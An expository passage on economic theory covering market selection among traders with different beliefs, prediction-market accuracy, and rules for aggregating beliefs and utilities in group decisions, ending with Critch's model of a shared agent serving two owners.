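| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of discount factor | −0.105 | −0.041 |
| Relative entropy | 0.023 | 0.081 |
| Survival index | −0.128 | −0.122 |

Ben survives and the price moves towards 0.4. Ana has the better model and makes better bets, but she consumes 10 per cent of her wealth each round, while Ben consumes 4 per cent. The difference between the indexes is small, so the outcome takes a long time to become clear. If exactly 60 per cent of rounds produce A, Ben is 1.8 times as rich as Ana after 100 rounds and about 400 times as rich after 1,000. The actual number of As varies, so luck could keep Ana ahead for thousands of rounds.

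The index does not include attitudes to risk, which is surprising because cautious traders bet less. Blume and Easley (1992) studied traders with fixed saving rules and found that accurate forecasters could lose out if nobody maximised expected logarithmic wealth. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and found that, among those with the same discount factor, traders who predicted accurately prospered most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto-optimal allocation in an economy with bounded resources.

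The reason lies in how Pareto-optimal allocations divide consumption. After any history of t rounds,

Ben's marginal utility / Ana's marginal utility = k × (β_Ana^t × P_Ana) / (β_Ben^t × P_Ben)

where k is a constant, β is a discount factor and P is the probability that a trader's model gave to the history. Suppose the right-hand side grows without limit. Total consumption is bounded, so Ana's marginal utility can't fall to zero. Ben's must therefore rise without limit, which means that his consumption shrinks to nothing. His attitude to risk affects how quickly this happens, but not whether it does.

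### What it costs to learn

When traders learn, which of them gain wealth depends on how much they have to learn. Suppose four traders start with equal wealth, have logarithmic utility and reinvest everything. Xenia knows the chance of A is 0.6. Zoe thinks it is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.7, with equal probability. Ella starts with her flat prior. Yusuf thinks the chance may be different after an A than after a B, and he has a flat prior for each. A then occurs in 60 per cent of rounds, whether the previous round was an A or a B.

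| Rounds | Xenia's wealth divided by Zoe's | Divided by Ella's | Divided by Yusuf's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 26 | 326 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 81 | 3,250 |

Zoe's wealth relative to Xenia's never falls by more than a factor of three, because Zoe gave the true model a prior probability of one third. Ella's forecasts also approach 0.6, but her errors shrink so slowly that her wealth relative to Xenia's keeps falling, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Yusuf has to estimate two probabilities, so his relative wealth falls in proportion to one over the number of rounds. Ella's and Yusuf's shares of total wealth both approach zero, even though they learn the truth.

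Blume and Easley's 2006 article in *Econometrica* establishes the general result that if several Bayesian traders all consider the true model, wealth shifts towards those with fewer parameters to estimate. This has no lasting effect on the price, since everyone's forecasts converge on the same number.

A short list of models is an advantage only if it includes the true one. Cleo's list contains only 0.7 and 0.4. If she traded against Ella, Ella would be about twice as rich as Cleo after 100 rounds with 60 As, and about 500 million times as rich after 1,000 rounds with 600 As.

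*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) connects these results to regret, a standard measure in computer science. A trader's regret is how much more their log wealth would have grown under the best fixed division of wealth, chosen with hindsight. The difference between two traders' regrets equals the change in the logarithm of their wealth ratio. A trader therefore survives if and only if their regret stays within a fixed amount of every rival's.

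Computer scientists have designed "no-regret" algorithms, whose average regret per round falls to zero whatever sequence of outcomes occurs. For the best of these, total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, which researchers usually count as success. That may not be enough in a market, because a Bayesian such as Zoe has bounded regret relative to Xenia and so drives a trader using the algorithm out of the market. Ella's method is one of these algorithms under another name, and her regret stays logarithmic even if the outcomes follow no fixed probability.

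Zoe's advantage is fragile, though. A Bayesian whose list omits the truth, even if it comes close, loses a fixed amount of log wealth per round on average, and their share of wealth falls toward zero against any no-regret learner. Easley and colleagues show the same for a Bayesian whose list includes the truth but who makes small random errors in weighting the latest observation, even if the errors average zero.

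A Bayesian trader can also be slow to adapt when the probabilities change. Suppose the chance of A is 0.7 for 1,000 rounds and then drops to 0.4. Both values are on Cleo's list, but by then she is so sure of 0.7 that she needs about 960 more rounds to give the two values equal weight. Easley and colleagues propose a modified update that stops the weight on any model from becoming negligible. With this update, regret stays bounded when the probabilities are stable and grows only logarithmically when they shift among the listed models. For a trader who doubts the list, they suggest running a no-regret algorithm in the background and switching to it if the Bayesian method falls too far behind.

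### How slowly wealth moves

Traders lose wealth much more slowly when their errors are small. Against Xenia, a trader who is sure of 0.7 loses half their relative wealth in about 31 rounds. A trader who is sure of 0.61 takes about 3,300 rounds, or 275 years at one round a month, because an error one tenth as large costs about one hundredth as much per round.

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model calibrated to a growing economy. Some investors in the model are wrong about the economy's average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones disappear in the limit, but Yan calls the process "excessively slow". Over the working life of an investor or a fund, the theory of market selection may therefore predict little about who holds the wealth. It works best when traders bet repeatedly, their errors are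 large and the results come quickly.

### Economies in which the wrong trader survives

The survival index relies on several assumptions, and economists have found a failure for almost every one of them.

In an incomplete market, traders can't bet on every state, so the better forecaster may have no way to profit from a rival's mistake. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how optimists can then come to dominate the market. If optimists bid up the price of an asset, traders with correct beliefs may decide that saving isn't worthwhile and consume more now. This is the best choice by their own preferences, but they lose their share of wealth as a result.

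The effect of saving is easiest to see when returns are fixed. Suppose the only asset multiplies savings by 1.21 in state A and by 0.81 in state B. Ana and Xenia both have a discount factor of 0.9 and a relative risk aversion of 0.5. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises in percentage terms. It equals 1 for logarithmic utility, so Ana and Xenia are less cautious than traders with logarithmic utility. Xenia saves 84.3 per cent of her wealth each round. Ana saves 87.6 per cent because she expects a higher return. Both earn the same return on their savings, so the difference in saving alone raises Ana's wealth relative to Xenia's about 49-fold over 100 rounds. With logarithmic utility they would save the same fraction and neither would gain on the other. Sandroni also points out that incomplete markets still favour traders who combine logarithmic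 utility with correct beliefs.

Another assumption is that the economy's total resources are bounded. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, find that selection also works in a growing economy if relative risk aversion is bounded, but little beyond that case. Even then, differences in traders' preferences matter. In a growing economy, traders expect to be richer later, and those with higher relative risk aversion are less willing to save for a time when they will need the money less. Growth therefore lowers each trader's survival index by their relative risk aversion multiplied by the growth rate. Suppose consumption grows by 3 per cent per round, Ana and Ben are equally patient, and their relative risk aversion is 5 and 2. Ana then loses 0.09 per round relative to Ben through lower saving, which outweighs the 0.0585 she gains through accuracy, so Ben takes over. Yan finds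 that even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor with substantially wrong beliefs to dominate.

The index also assumes that traders add up discounted utility from each period. Economists often use recursive preferences instead, which separate a person's dislike of risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time. According to *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2020), Jaroslav Borovička showed in 2020 that traders with such preferences can survive together in the long run even when their beliefs differ.

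*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) shows that irrational traders can significantly affect prices even when their wealth is negligible. Claims on rare events make this possible. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is one in 100,000, and traders who know this own 99.9 per cent of the wealth. The rest belongs to someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent. If all of them have logarithmic utility, a claim on the disaster costs about eleven times what it would if everyone knew the true chance. In this example the effect would fade as the mistaken trader's share shrank further, but it can last in economies where people consume only at the end and mistaken traders greatly overestimate the chance of very unlikely events.

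### Skill against luck

Prices can also be right in the long run when the skilled traders vanish. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) starts with an urn that contains one red and one white ball. In each round someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The skilled traders see the contents of the urn before every draw. Each unskilled trader is certain that the chance of red is fixed, and every value between 0 and 1 is believed by some trader.

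All the unskilled traders are wrong, since the chance changes with every draw. But the urn's composition gradually settles at some value, and one of them picked that value, though nobody could have known in advance which trader it would be. If we weight all values equally, the average of the unskilled traders' probabilities for any sequence equals its true probability, by de Finetti's theorem.

As a group, the unskilled traders therefore forecast as well as the skilled ones, so which group gains wealth depends on how much each saves. Each unskilled trader expects a very high return on bets that others consider foolish. If relative risk aversion is below 1, this expectation makes them save more, and as a group they end up with all the wealth. When risk aversion is 0.5, their consumption relative to the skilled group's grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. The price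 still becomes correct, because the lucky trader's belief matches the urn's eventual composition.

The example needs a continuum of beliefs, because with finitely many traders the chance that one of them had picked exactly the right value would be zero. The case is extreme, but it shows why great wealth is poor evidence of skill in a market with many different strategies.

### Trusting the price

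All these traders ignore what the price might reveal about other people's beliefs. Many gamblers bet only a fraction of what the Kelly criterion recommends, usually to reduce risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this has another interpretation. Betting a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as making the full bet with the belief

λ × own belief + (1 − λ) × price

A cautious gambler therefore behaves like someone who partly trusts the market. If everyone bets cautiously, wealth shifts more slowly because the traders' effective beliefs are closer together. When the 100 simulated traders bet a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread, and the price kept reacting to recent outcomes instead of settling near the long-run frequency.

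When no trader is close to the truth, partial trust in the price can make the price much more accurate. Suppose Ana and Ben each give 20 per cent weight to their own view and 80 per cent to the price. If Ana owned almost everything, the price would be near 0.7 and Ben would act on a belief of 0.64. That is closer than Ana's belief to the true probability of 0.6, so he would gain wealth. If Ben owned almost everything, the price would be near 0.4, Ana would act on a belief of 0.46, and she would gain wealth. Neither can end up with almost all the wealth, and the price fluctuates around 0.61, where their effective beliefs are equally inaccurate.

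Dindo and Massari prove that a price formed this way can be more accurate than the best individual view. The traders' own views must err in opposite directions, because otherwise no mixture of them improves on the best one. The traders must also give the price enough weight. If Ana and Ben each gave their own view the same weight, above about 0.69, Ana would still drive Ben out. If Ana ignored the price completely, the price could never become more accurate than her view.

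The more these traders trust the price, the more accurate it eventually becomes, as long as they keep some weight on their own views. If everyone relied on the price alone, nothing would determine it. Greater trust also makes an inaccurate price slower to correct. In practice, traders see prices rather than the average belief, and the two are equal only under conditions such as logarithmic utility and constant total resources. Dindo and Massari find that the price is a better guide when traders are more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies, and a worse one when they are less risk-averse.

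Other recent work reaches similar conclusions using survival rules that aren't based on trade. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (Innocenti and Rozzi, 2026) simulates agents who receive private signals and are more likely to drop out if their beliefs are far from the true probability. Some agents, called conformists, decide how much to trust each signal by choosing the interpretation that brings them closer to the population's average belief. Conformists become the largest group at every level of uncertainty tested. Following the average makes their beliefs less erratic, and the average stays fairly accurate because inaccurate agents keep leaving.

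However, the conformists would do less well against standard agents who understood that the state changes. The standard agents in this comparison know how reliable the signals are, but they treat the evidence from all periods as if it concerned one fixed state. If the state is A in 70 per cent of periods, they end up certain of A, and they do badly under the survival rule because their belief is so far from 0.7.

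In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, Zhang (2026) assumes that rational traders profit from the errors of less rational ones, who benefit from the liquidity that rational traders provide. The model shows that both types can persist under this assumption, but it has no beliefs or prices, so it doesn't explain how these benefits arise.

### How accurate prediction markets are

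In a prediction market, people trade claims on events such as election results, and observers read the price as a probability. Wealthier traders have more influence on the price, so it may differ from the average opinion of the traders or of the public.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested whether unrepresentative traders bias prices in political prediction markets. They used trading records that the US exchange Kalshi supplied for the month before the 2024 election. Kalshi's election traders were 86 per cent male, and half were under 30. Critics had argued that such a group would overestimate Donald Trump's chances.

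People who made a single trade put 73 per cent of their volume on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns. Those with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79 per cent of all volume. They put 64 per cent of their volume in the main contracts on Trump and had the highest returns. Among traders with more than 100 trades, which candidate they bet on was unrelated to how their home areas voted.

Crane and Strumpf compared forecasts by their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25.

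| Forecasts of the 2024 national race | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Kalshi and three other betting markets without tight limits | 0.166 to 0.185 |
| PredictIt, with a limit of $850 per trader and contract | 0.219 |
| Three models based on polls | 0.241 to 0.252 |

Kalshi also scored better than the available poll-based models in all seven battleground states. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the national scores all concern one outcome. The markets' figures correspond to giving Trump a 57 to 59 per cent chance when the models gave him about 50, so anyone who leaned slightly towards Trump for any reason would have scored just as well. The battleground states all went the same way, so they aren't seven independent tests.

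In the House races, the FiveThirtyEight model predicted more accurately than Kalshi, scoring 0.192 against 0.241 across 24 districts. Kalshi's contracts on these races opened six days before the election and attracted less than $250,000 in total, which fits the idea that prices are accurate only when there is enough money at stake to draw in well-informed traders. PredictIt's score also fits this idea, since its limit on bets prevents confident traders from having more influence. But its traders and fees may also differ from those of the other markets, so the limit may not fully explain its score.

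None of this shows selection over time. Kalshi's election markets were open for only a month, and 63 per cent of the trading was in the last five days. Active traders dominated the price mainly because they brought more money and traded more often, not because earlier wins had made them rich. Blume and Easley suggest that prediction markets may owe their accuracy at least as much to traders learning from prices as to selection. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow the same traders through many elections and record how their wealth changed and whether they revised their forecasts when the price moved.

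## Forming one group decision from different beliefs

In a market, Ana and Ben can hold different claims, so neither has to accept the other's view. But a family, a company board or a government often has to choose one policy for everybody, which requires a way to turn its members' beliefs and interests into a single choice.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The problem has a well-known solution when the members agree on the probabilities. In 1955 Harsanyi assumed that the group and each of its members rank policies by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two policies whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

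To see why, suppose Ana and Ben are the only members. By Harsanyi's condition, the group's expected utility from a policy can depend only on Ana's and Ben's expected utilities. If the group tosses a coin to choose between two policies, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two policies, and the same must hold for the group. The only functions of two numbers that always preserve averages in this way are weighted sums plus a constant.

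The condition doesn't determine the weights, and it allows negative ones. All the weights are positive if the group must also prefer a policy whenever some member prefers it and no member prefers the alternative. Harsanyi took the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total well-being. Dietrich (2021) notes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that this reading is controversial, because the utilities that explain a person's choices between gambles may not measure how well that person's life goes.

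### When the members disagree about the probabilities

Now suppose Ana and Ben keep their own probabilities for A, 0.7 and 0.4, and consider a joint project that would change their utilities as follows:

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | +4 | −5 | −1 |
| State B | −8 | +4 | −4 |
| Expected change by own beliefs | +0.4 | +0.4 | |

Both want the project. But if the group averages their probabilities to get 0.55 and adds up their utilities, it expects a loss of 2.35. Any other group probability would also give an expected loss, because their total utility is negative in both states.

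Unequal weights could get this project accepted, but they wouldn't work for every project. Suppose a project affects only Ana, who gains 2 in state A and loses 4 in state B. She expects to gain 0.2 and Ben is indifferent, but a group that gives A a probability of 0.55 would reject it. The group must use Ana's probability of 0.7 to agree with her about every project that affects only her, and Ben's probability of 0.4 to agree with him about every project that affects only him. It can't use both, so it has to give one of them no weight.

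Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved an early general result of this kind. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and to make Pareto-optimal choices. A group can meet these requirements only if its procedure for beliefs is dictatorial, meaning that it always takes its probabilities from the same member.

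Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, dropped the requirement to keep beliefs and values separate. The group need only satisfy Savage's axioms and prefer a policy whenever every member does. Under some technical conditions, it must still copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If the group must also adopt any member's preference that nobody opposes, as with the project that affects only Ana, no group preference meets all the requirements. The technical conditions exclude some easy cases, such as Ana and Ben having the same utilities. The group could then average their probabilities without ever going against a preference they shared.

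A group can respect every unanimous preference if it gives up having a probability of its own. It could add Ana's expected utility by her beliefs to Ben's by his, which gives the joint project a score of 0.8. But such a group favours Ana in state A, where a unit for her counts 0.7 and a unit for Ben counts 0.4. It would agree in advance to take a whole unit from Ben in that state to give Ana 0.6. (A theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch concerns a shared agent that makes choices of this kind.)

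### The duel and spurious unanimity

The impossibility results are less troubling if a group shouldn't follow every unanimous preference. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) argues for this with the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling the duel off and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Both men put their own chance of winning at 85 per cent or more, so each expects to gain at least 0.1 by fighting. But they can't both be right about their chances, and their average utility is −2 whoever wins.

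In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity because it rests on incompatible beliefs. He gives the example of a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer, Westernised neighbour. Some dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without changing much. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge if everyone agrees.

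Mongin thinks the organisation should not treat this agreement as a case for building. In his view, an outsider's reason to act must come from the considerations behind a preference, not from the preference alone, and here those considerations conflict. He doesn't conclude that the bridge would be a mistake or assume that anyone is irrational. Such cases aren't rare. If two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, Savage's axioms imply that they agree on infinitely many choices for opposite reasons.

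The argument is convincing for the duel, where one of the men is about to die because he misjudged his chances. It is harder to accept for the project that affects only Ana, because her interests don't clash with Ben's and a group that rejects the project overrules her about a risk only she would bear.

Choices also don't fully reveal beliefs. Ana's bets fit a probability of 0.7 for A, but they would also fit a probability of 0.5 if she valued each unit 7/3 as much in state A as in state B. Ben's bets would also fit a probability of 0.5 if he valued each unit two thirds as much in A as in B. Ana and Ben would then have the same beliefs, and their shared support for the joint project would not be spurious. Dietrich describes two opposite reactions. Some theorists become more wary of unanimity, since it could always hide a conflict of beliefs, while others reject the notion of spurious unanimity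 and go back to respecting all shared preferences.

### Following the members only where their beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues propose that a group should have to follow its members' unanimous view only when they agree on how likely each policy is to produce each outcome. If all members are indifferent between two such policies, the group must be indifferent too. This condition holds if and only if the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with belief weights that add up to one.

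A condition about probabilities the members agree on can determine what the group believes even when they disagree. Suppose every member gives an event a probability of one half. Each is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event occurs and winning it if the event doesn't occur. The condition requires the group to be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues build on this to show that the group's probability for any event can depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, the group's probability must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. The proof assumes that events can be divided as finely as needed.

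Some of the weights can be negative. A group that gave A a probability of 0.9 would satisfy the condition, with a weight of 5/3 on Ana's belief and −2/3 on Ben's. In 2021, Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu proposed a different condition, which Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe as an imaginary exchange of beliefs. The group must follow a unanimous preference only if each member would still have it after adopting any other member's probabilities. The preference for the duel fails this test because each man would refuse to fight if he held his opponent's beliefs.

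Billot and Qu's condition covers every case in which the members agree on the probabilities, because exchanging identical beliefs changes nothing. It also covers some cases in which they disagree. Suppose a policy makes Ana and Ben each lose 1 in state A and gain 4 in state B. Both want it under either of their beliefs, a 0.4 or a 0.7 chance of A, so the group must want it too, but a group that gave A a probability of 0.9 would reject it. The condition therefore rules out negative weights and leaves ordinary averages, which put the group's probability between 0.4 and 0.7.

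Even a probability that everyone agrees on can be a poor guide. In an example from Mongin, with numbers added, 10 per cent of the balls in an urn are white. Nora and Omar each privately draw a white ball and put it back. Each then gives a 10 per cent probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even, since that requires the other to have drawn white too. But someone who hears both answers can infer that both drew white, so the total is certainly even. Under Gilboa and colleagues' condition, the group must still give a probability of 10 per cent.

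Pivato and Tchouante (2024) point out in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that a planner who knows enough about the members' beliefs to apply the condition also knows enough to combine their private information. Nora and Omar could do this themselves by telling each other their probabilities, and both would then be certain.

Dietrich raises the related objection that group members can agree on a probability because of conflicting beliefs. Some people may think Brexit will harm the British economy because they believe the government's advisers said so and are right. Others may think so because they believe the advisers denied it and are wrong. Both groups would then oppose Brexit because of the same forecast.

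### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities for each state, then rescales the results to add up to one. With only two states, this is the same as taking the weighted geometric mean of the members' odds. If Ana and Ben have equal weights, linear pooling gives A a probability of 0.550. Logarithmic pooling gives odds of √(7/3 × 2/3), or about 1.247, which is a probability of 0.555.

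The two methods differ more in how they handle evidence. Ana and Ben both consider the earlier gauge reading three times as likely if the state is going to be A. The group can pool their probabilities and then update the result by Bayes' rule, or it can have each of them update first and then pool the results.

| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.786 | 0.771 |
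| Logarithmic pooling | 0.789 | 0.789 |

With logarithmic pooling, the group reaches the same probability whether it pools before or after updating on the reading. The reading triples both members' odds, so it also triples their geometric mean. With linear pooling, the order matters. If the group pools first, its probability is 0.55, and tripling the odds gives 3.67, a probability of 0.786. If the members update first, their probabilities become 0.875 and 0.667, which average 0.771.

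A group that always averages its members' current probabilities will therefore lose money to anyone who notices. Before the reading, it would pay up to 0.786 for an A claim, with the sale cancelled if the gauge gives any other reading. If the gauge gives that reading, the group will sell the claim back for 0.771, losing 0.015 whichever state occurs. A small side bet on the reading can make the loss certain. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, use this kind of argument, known as a Dutch book, to conclude that groups should update by Bayes' rule.

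In Dietrich's version of the duel, the order of pooling and updating changes the decision. The second man no longer minds dying, so the average utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. The men then learn that the second man doesn't have a superior weapon.

| | First man's chance of winning | Group's expected utility from the duel |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, pool then update | 0.83 | 0.08 |
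| Linear, update then pool | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Logarithmic, either order | 0.80 | 0.01 |

A linear group could plan to allow the duel if it learned that no such weapon existed, and then forbid the duel after learning exactly that.

The problem comes from keeping the weights fixed. The market price of an A claim was also a weighted average of Ana's and Ben's beliefs, but it followed Bayes' rule after the same reading because the reading raised Ana's share of their wealth from 0.50 to 0.57. Dietrich shows that a group can't get the same result by basing the weights only on its members' current beliefs. Wealth works as a weight because it reflects how well each trader predicted earlier evidence.

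Dietrich also proves that, with three or more states, only rules that combine members' utilities by a weighted sum and their beliefs by logarithmic pooling meet three requirements. The group must update by Bayes' rule, respond smoothly to changes in its members' beliefs, and be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are indifferent and have identical beliefs about everything. This last requirement is weaker than Gilboa and colleagues' condition, which applies whenever the members agree on the probabilities relevant to the choice.

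Logarithmic pooling can change a probability that every member agrees on. Suppose two members each give A and B a probability of 0.5, and B can happen in two ways. One member gives these ways probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, and the other gives them 0.05 and 0.45. Linear pooling leaves A at 0.5. Logarithmic pooling takes geometric means, which are 0.5 for A and 0.15 for each way B can happen, and rescales them to sum to 1. This raises A to 0.625. The group is then more confident of A than either member, only because the members disagree about how B would happen. If they hadn't distinguished the two ways, the group would have stayed at 0.5.

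Dietrich replies that agreement on A may rest on conflicting beliefs, and that people's own probabilities also tend to change when someone describes the possibilities in finer detail. These are reasons not to insist on 0.5, but they don't explain why a dispute about B should make A more likely.

Logarithmic pooling also gives every member with a positive weight a veto, because the group assigns zero probability to any state that one of them considers impossible. This helps in the urn example. Nora has ruled out the cases in which she drew a black ball, and Omar has done the same for his draw. If the states are the four combinations of draws, the only one left is two white balls, so the group correctly concludes that the total is even. But a member who rules out a state for no good reason also vetoes it for the group.

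Neither method can combine less conclusive private evidence properly. Suppose Cleo and Dan both start at even odds between the models 0.7 and 0.4, and each privately sees three As and a B in four separate rounds. Each then gives the 0.7 model a probability of 0.73. Both methods leave the group at 0.73, but all eight rounds together support 0.88. Members should therefore share their evidence first and use pooling only for the differences that remain.

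Pivato and Tchouante argue that different ways of combining beliefs suit different situations, and that a group should settle its beliefs separately from the weights it gives to its members' interests. Settling beliefs is a question about evidence, while choosing weights is an ethical question. Their condition for the ethical question applies only to gambles on events whose probability people with very different beliefs would nearly agree on, such as whether a distant decimal of an unknown quantity is even. From this condition they derive a weighted sum of utilities, leaving the group's beliefs open. Separating the two questions seems right, because the urn and the eight rounds call for different calculations even if the members' interests are the same in both.

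### Groups that keep a range of beliefs

A group can also decline to settle on one probability. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) allows members and groups to consider several models plausible. For example, the French government might put the chance of at least 4°C of global warming under some European policy between 10 and 50 per cent, while the British government puts it between 40 and 60. Members and groups clearly prefer one policy to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every model they consider plausible.

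Danan and colleagues first weaken the requirement to follow unanimous preferences so that it covers only clear ones. If the group gives weight to every member's interests, it can then use only models that all members consider plausible. In the example, the group's range must lie between 40 and 50 per cent, which makes the group more certain than either government. But Ana and Ben each have a single model, and their models differ, so the earlier impossibility result applies again and the group has to ignore one of them.

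The second condition is weaker still, because it makes a clear unanimous preference binding only if the members have the same tastes over all the outcomes at stake. A group can always satisfy it by using only averages of models that its members consider plausible. The two governments' joint range can then lie anywhere between 10 and 60 per cent, and Ana and Ben's anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, Alon and Gayer (2016) likewise derive a set of group beliefs that contains only averages of the members' beliefs. Some welfare tests for trades use the same set, including one that *Robust Social Planning* (2025) describes as a special case of Danan and colleagues' framework.

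If Ana and Ben's group keeps the whole range of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.7 and gives Ana and Ben equal weight, it rejects their joint project because the project lowers total utility in both states. But the range doesn't settle whether the group should pay 0.5 for an A claim, which is worth buying if the probability of A is 0.7 but not if it is 0.4. A wider range leaves more such choices open. Danan and colleagues let the group settle them by weighing a policy's worst expected result against its best, with more weight on the worst if the group is cautious.

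These conditions ignore members who can't decide. Kurata and Nakamura argue that this indecision is also informative, and propose that if no member considers one policy at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either. Suppose two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which gives each of them a utility of 0. The reform gives the first politician 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives the second −70 in state A and 30 in state B. Both consider every probability of A from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible.

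The first politician expects to gain 10 from the reform at a probability of 0.8, and the second expects the same gain at 0.2. So neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, and under the new principle the group can't say so either. But the reform lowers their average utility by 20 in both states, so a group that weighs them equally clearly prefers the status quo. The politicians' agreement is spurious even though they have the same range of beliefs, because each relies on a different part of that range. Kurata and Nakamura prove that under this principle a group must either take its utilities from one member or give weight only to members who all hold the same single model.

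They then limit the principle to cases in which the members have the same tastes. Suppose both politicians would get 30 from the reform in state A and −70 in state B, so the reform is worthwhile only if A's probability is at least 0.7. One politician considers probabilities of A from 0.6 to 0.8 plausible, and the other considers 0.2 to 0.3 plausible. Neither thinks the reform is at least as good as the status quo. Danan and colleagues' second condition would still allow the group to adopt 0.8 as its only probability of A and choose the reform.

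Kurata and Nakamura's limited principle forbids this. Whichever plausible model we pick from each member, the group's range must contain some average of those models. For the two politicians, any single probability from 0.3 to 0.6 satisfies the principle. Kurata and Nakamura also extend Billot and Qu's belief exchange to ranges of models, and find that it restricts the group's beliefs in the same way as the conditions based on shared tastes.

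For the French and British governments, the limited principle requires the joint range to include everything from 40 to 50 per cent, because both consider those probabilities plausible. Danan and colleagues' second condition keeps that range between 10 and 60 per cent. The group can no longer discard a model that all its members take seriously, but it can't settle on a single probability. If a sea wall is worth building only when the chance of such warming is above 45 per cent, the two governments will have no clear joint preference about building it.

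## A shared agent acting for owners who disagree

The groups in the last section made one choice at a time. A group can also set up an agent, such as a fund manager or a robot, that makes decisions for years as new evidence comes in. Its owners have to agree in advance how it should respond to whatever it observes. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks which instructions are Pareto optimal when two owners have different utilities and different models of the environment. The paper's examples are a couple with a household robot and two countries that could build a powerful AI system together or race to build separate ones.

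### A hidden coin

At each step, the machine receives an observation and takes an action. The action may change the state of the environment, which the machine sees only through its observations. A policy is a rule that selects an action, or a lottery over actions, after every possible history. Each owner has a model of how states change and what the machine will observe, and a utility for every possible sequence of states. The owners must agree on which actions and observations are possible, but they needn't agree on which states exist. Each owner's model and utilities define a different partially observable Markov decision process, and a single policy has to serve both owners.

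Critch's proof starts by plotting every policy as a point on a graph. One axis shows the utility that Alice expects from the policy under her model, and the other shows what Bob expects under his. The machine can toss a coin at the outset to choose between two policies, which gives each owner the average of the two expected utilities. The points therefore fill a shape without dents. At any Pareto-optimal point on its edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it. This means that for some weights w_A and w_B, which add up to one, the policy maximises

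w_A × Alice's expected utility + w_B × Bob's expected utility

The weighted sum above is also a policy's expected utility in a world that begins with the toss of a hidden, weighted coin. With probability w_A, the world follows Alice's model and only her utility counts, and with probability w_B, it follows Bob's model and only his counts. A Pareto-optimal policy for Alice and Bob is therefore also the best policy for a single owner who doesn't know how the coin landed.

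That owner would use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities for the coin as observations came in. After any history, the machine should therefore take the action that maximises

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B

Here P_A is the probability Alice's model gave to the observations so far, given the machine's actions. E_A is the utility she would now expect from the action under her own model. P_B and E_B are the same quantities for Bob.

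The machine thus judges Alice's interests by her beliefs and Bob's by his. It also multiplies each owner's priority by the probability that the owner's model assigned to the machine's observations. If the owners have the same model, P_A and P_B are equal and drop out, which leaves the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

Suppose Ana and Ben own such a machine and start with equal priority. Their relative priority changes after each round exactly as their relative wealth did when they traded. Economists already used these probabilities in their formula for dividing consumption. Critch extends the idea to any decision, including actions that affect what the machine will observe later.

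The hidden coin is a strange fiction because it ties a question of fact to a question of value. Either the world works as Alice thinks and her wishes are the right ones to serve, or it works as Bob thinks and his are. Critch suggests that if a person's mind worked roughly this way, a shift in priorities caused by evidence might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

### Betting on the cake

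In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them, a whole one is worth 30, and none is worth 0. Alice thinks the cake has a 0.9 chance of looking red to the robot's sensors and a 0.1 chance of looking green, while Bob thinks the reverse.

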